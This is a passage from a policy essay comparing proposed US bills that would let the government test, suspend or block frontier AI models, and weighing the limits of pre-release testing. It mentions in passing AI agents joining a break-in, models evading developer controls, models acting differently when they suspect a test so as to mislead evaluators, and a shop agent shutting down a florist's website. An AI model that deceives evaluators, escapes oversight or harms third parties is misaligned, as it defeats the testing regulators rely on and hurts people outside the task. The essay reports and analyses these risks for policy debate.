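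Manufacturers must check a product against the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements before selling it, but most may do the check themselves. Outside assessors have to examine only some sensitive products, such as firewalls. The Act doesn't require officials to approve each new version, or let them stop a company from running an unfinished program in its own office. Software reformers never asked for either power. Both would be a pointless burden for most software, because unfinished programs rarely hurt strangers and a patch can repair most mistakes.

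### The bills that would let Washington stop a model

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to go further even before the summer. Their bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems. A company that refused to take part would owe at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is close to the AI Act's maximum fine for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

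Proposals multiplied after the break-in. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The government could also order shutdowns or restrictions itself, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Developers can already slow, suspend or shut down models they host, but they cannot do so for a model whose weights they have published, even if the law requires it.

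Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a draft that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about who should run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

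Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed picture of how such a power might work. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which she has since revised:

1. An independent evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The threshold is at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.
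2. The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and the order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and then go to court.

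A company that defied an order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. That is more than a quarter of OpenAI's average daily revenue in 2025, and the penalty for one violation lasting the whole of a 45-day order could reach $450 million. Wilful defiance would also be a crime. This is a much better use of criminal law than stretching the hacking statute, because an executive who ignores a written order knows she is violating it.

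The July version would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Developers would have gained a hearing and court review, which they do not get under export controls. But the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not have issued an order against a dangerous model trained with less computing power. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it.

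Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He is probably right when the draft is compared with June's export controls, which had no such threshold. The draft would give developers more legal certainty, which is of particular interest to Anthropic because it had to withdraw two models.

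The strongest texts appeared in early December. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues compare both with Trahan's revised bill.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
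| Senate draft, September | Not agreed | Release of a model judged unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Release or use, above the harm thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release of any advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Release of a model judged unacceptably dangerous |

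The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December texts with a Republican sponsor, and it would regulate more than individual models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could make a company set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep to them. It could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft adds liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the emergency power targets models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

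These differences matter most in case D. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so OpenAI would not have needed it for a research model it never planned to sell. The SAFE AI Act also requires tests before internal deployment, so it comes much closer to covering this case. Its emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed it on the day the draft appeared, most of its duties would not have applied to developers until June 2028.

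### The case against approval before release

Opponents of prior approval have a serious reply, starting with the government's limited capacity to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and in which the developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. How many models are tested before release then depends on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI had two teams and each needed eight weeks per model, it could review 13 models a year. If developers finished 30, the other 17 would be released untested. Without the deadline, those 17 would have to wait, and a safer model might be held back while a more dangerous one was already on sale.

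Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they regulate. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider courts less vulnerable to this, because a company would have to win over many judges in many states rather than one agency. The pool of experts is small, and they move between research, industry and government. Of those who worked on the Carnegie study of California's law by Ziosi et al., one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the state office that receives incident reports. An evaluator may therefore be assessing a former or future employer. These moves are not improper, and agencies need some staff with industry experience.

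The tests themselves are the weakest point. Anthropic's own audits failed to predict how badly Mythos 5 would behave. A government evaluator could also miss a rare failure, or be misled by a model that behaves differently when it concludes it is in a simulation.

The government's approval of GPT-5.6 did not make OpenAI's testing safe. The administration cleared the model for broad release about a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part. This doesn't prove that the approval was wrong, since OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test and customers were using a better protected version.

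Ziosi et al. describe this choice as an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. They propose collecting evidence first, which is the purpose of California's law. That is reasonable for rules about a model's character, because nobody yet knows what to require. It is less persuasive for containment, where the evidence already exists. To decide whether a hacking exercise is safe to begin, an official needs to check that the machines have no route to the internet and that somebody is watching the monitors, as an inspector checks a laboratory's seals and air filters before anyone opens a vial of virus. She does not need to predict what the model will do. The check could take an afternoon, and it would work equally well for a model that nobody intends to sell.

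That shortcut isn't available in Case C. Even if an official confirmed that the shop's agent had passed its tests, the agent could still shut down the florist's website in a situation the tests didn't cover. The loss of a week's sales would also be far too small for any of the bills' emergency powers, and a regulator looking for models that might kill 50 people would have no reason to hold one back over it.
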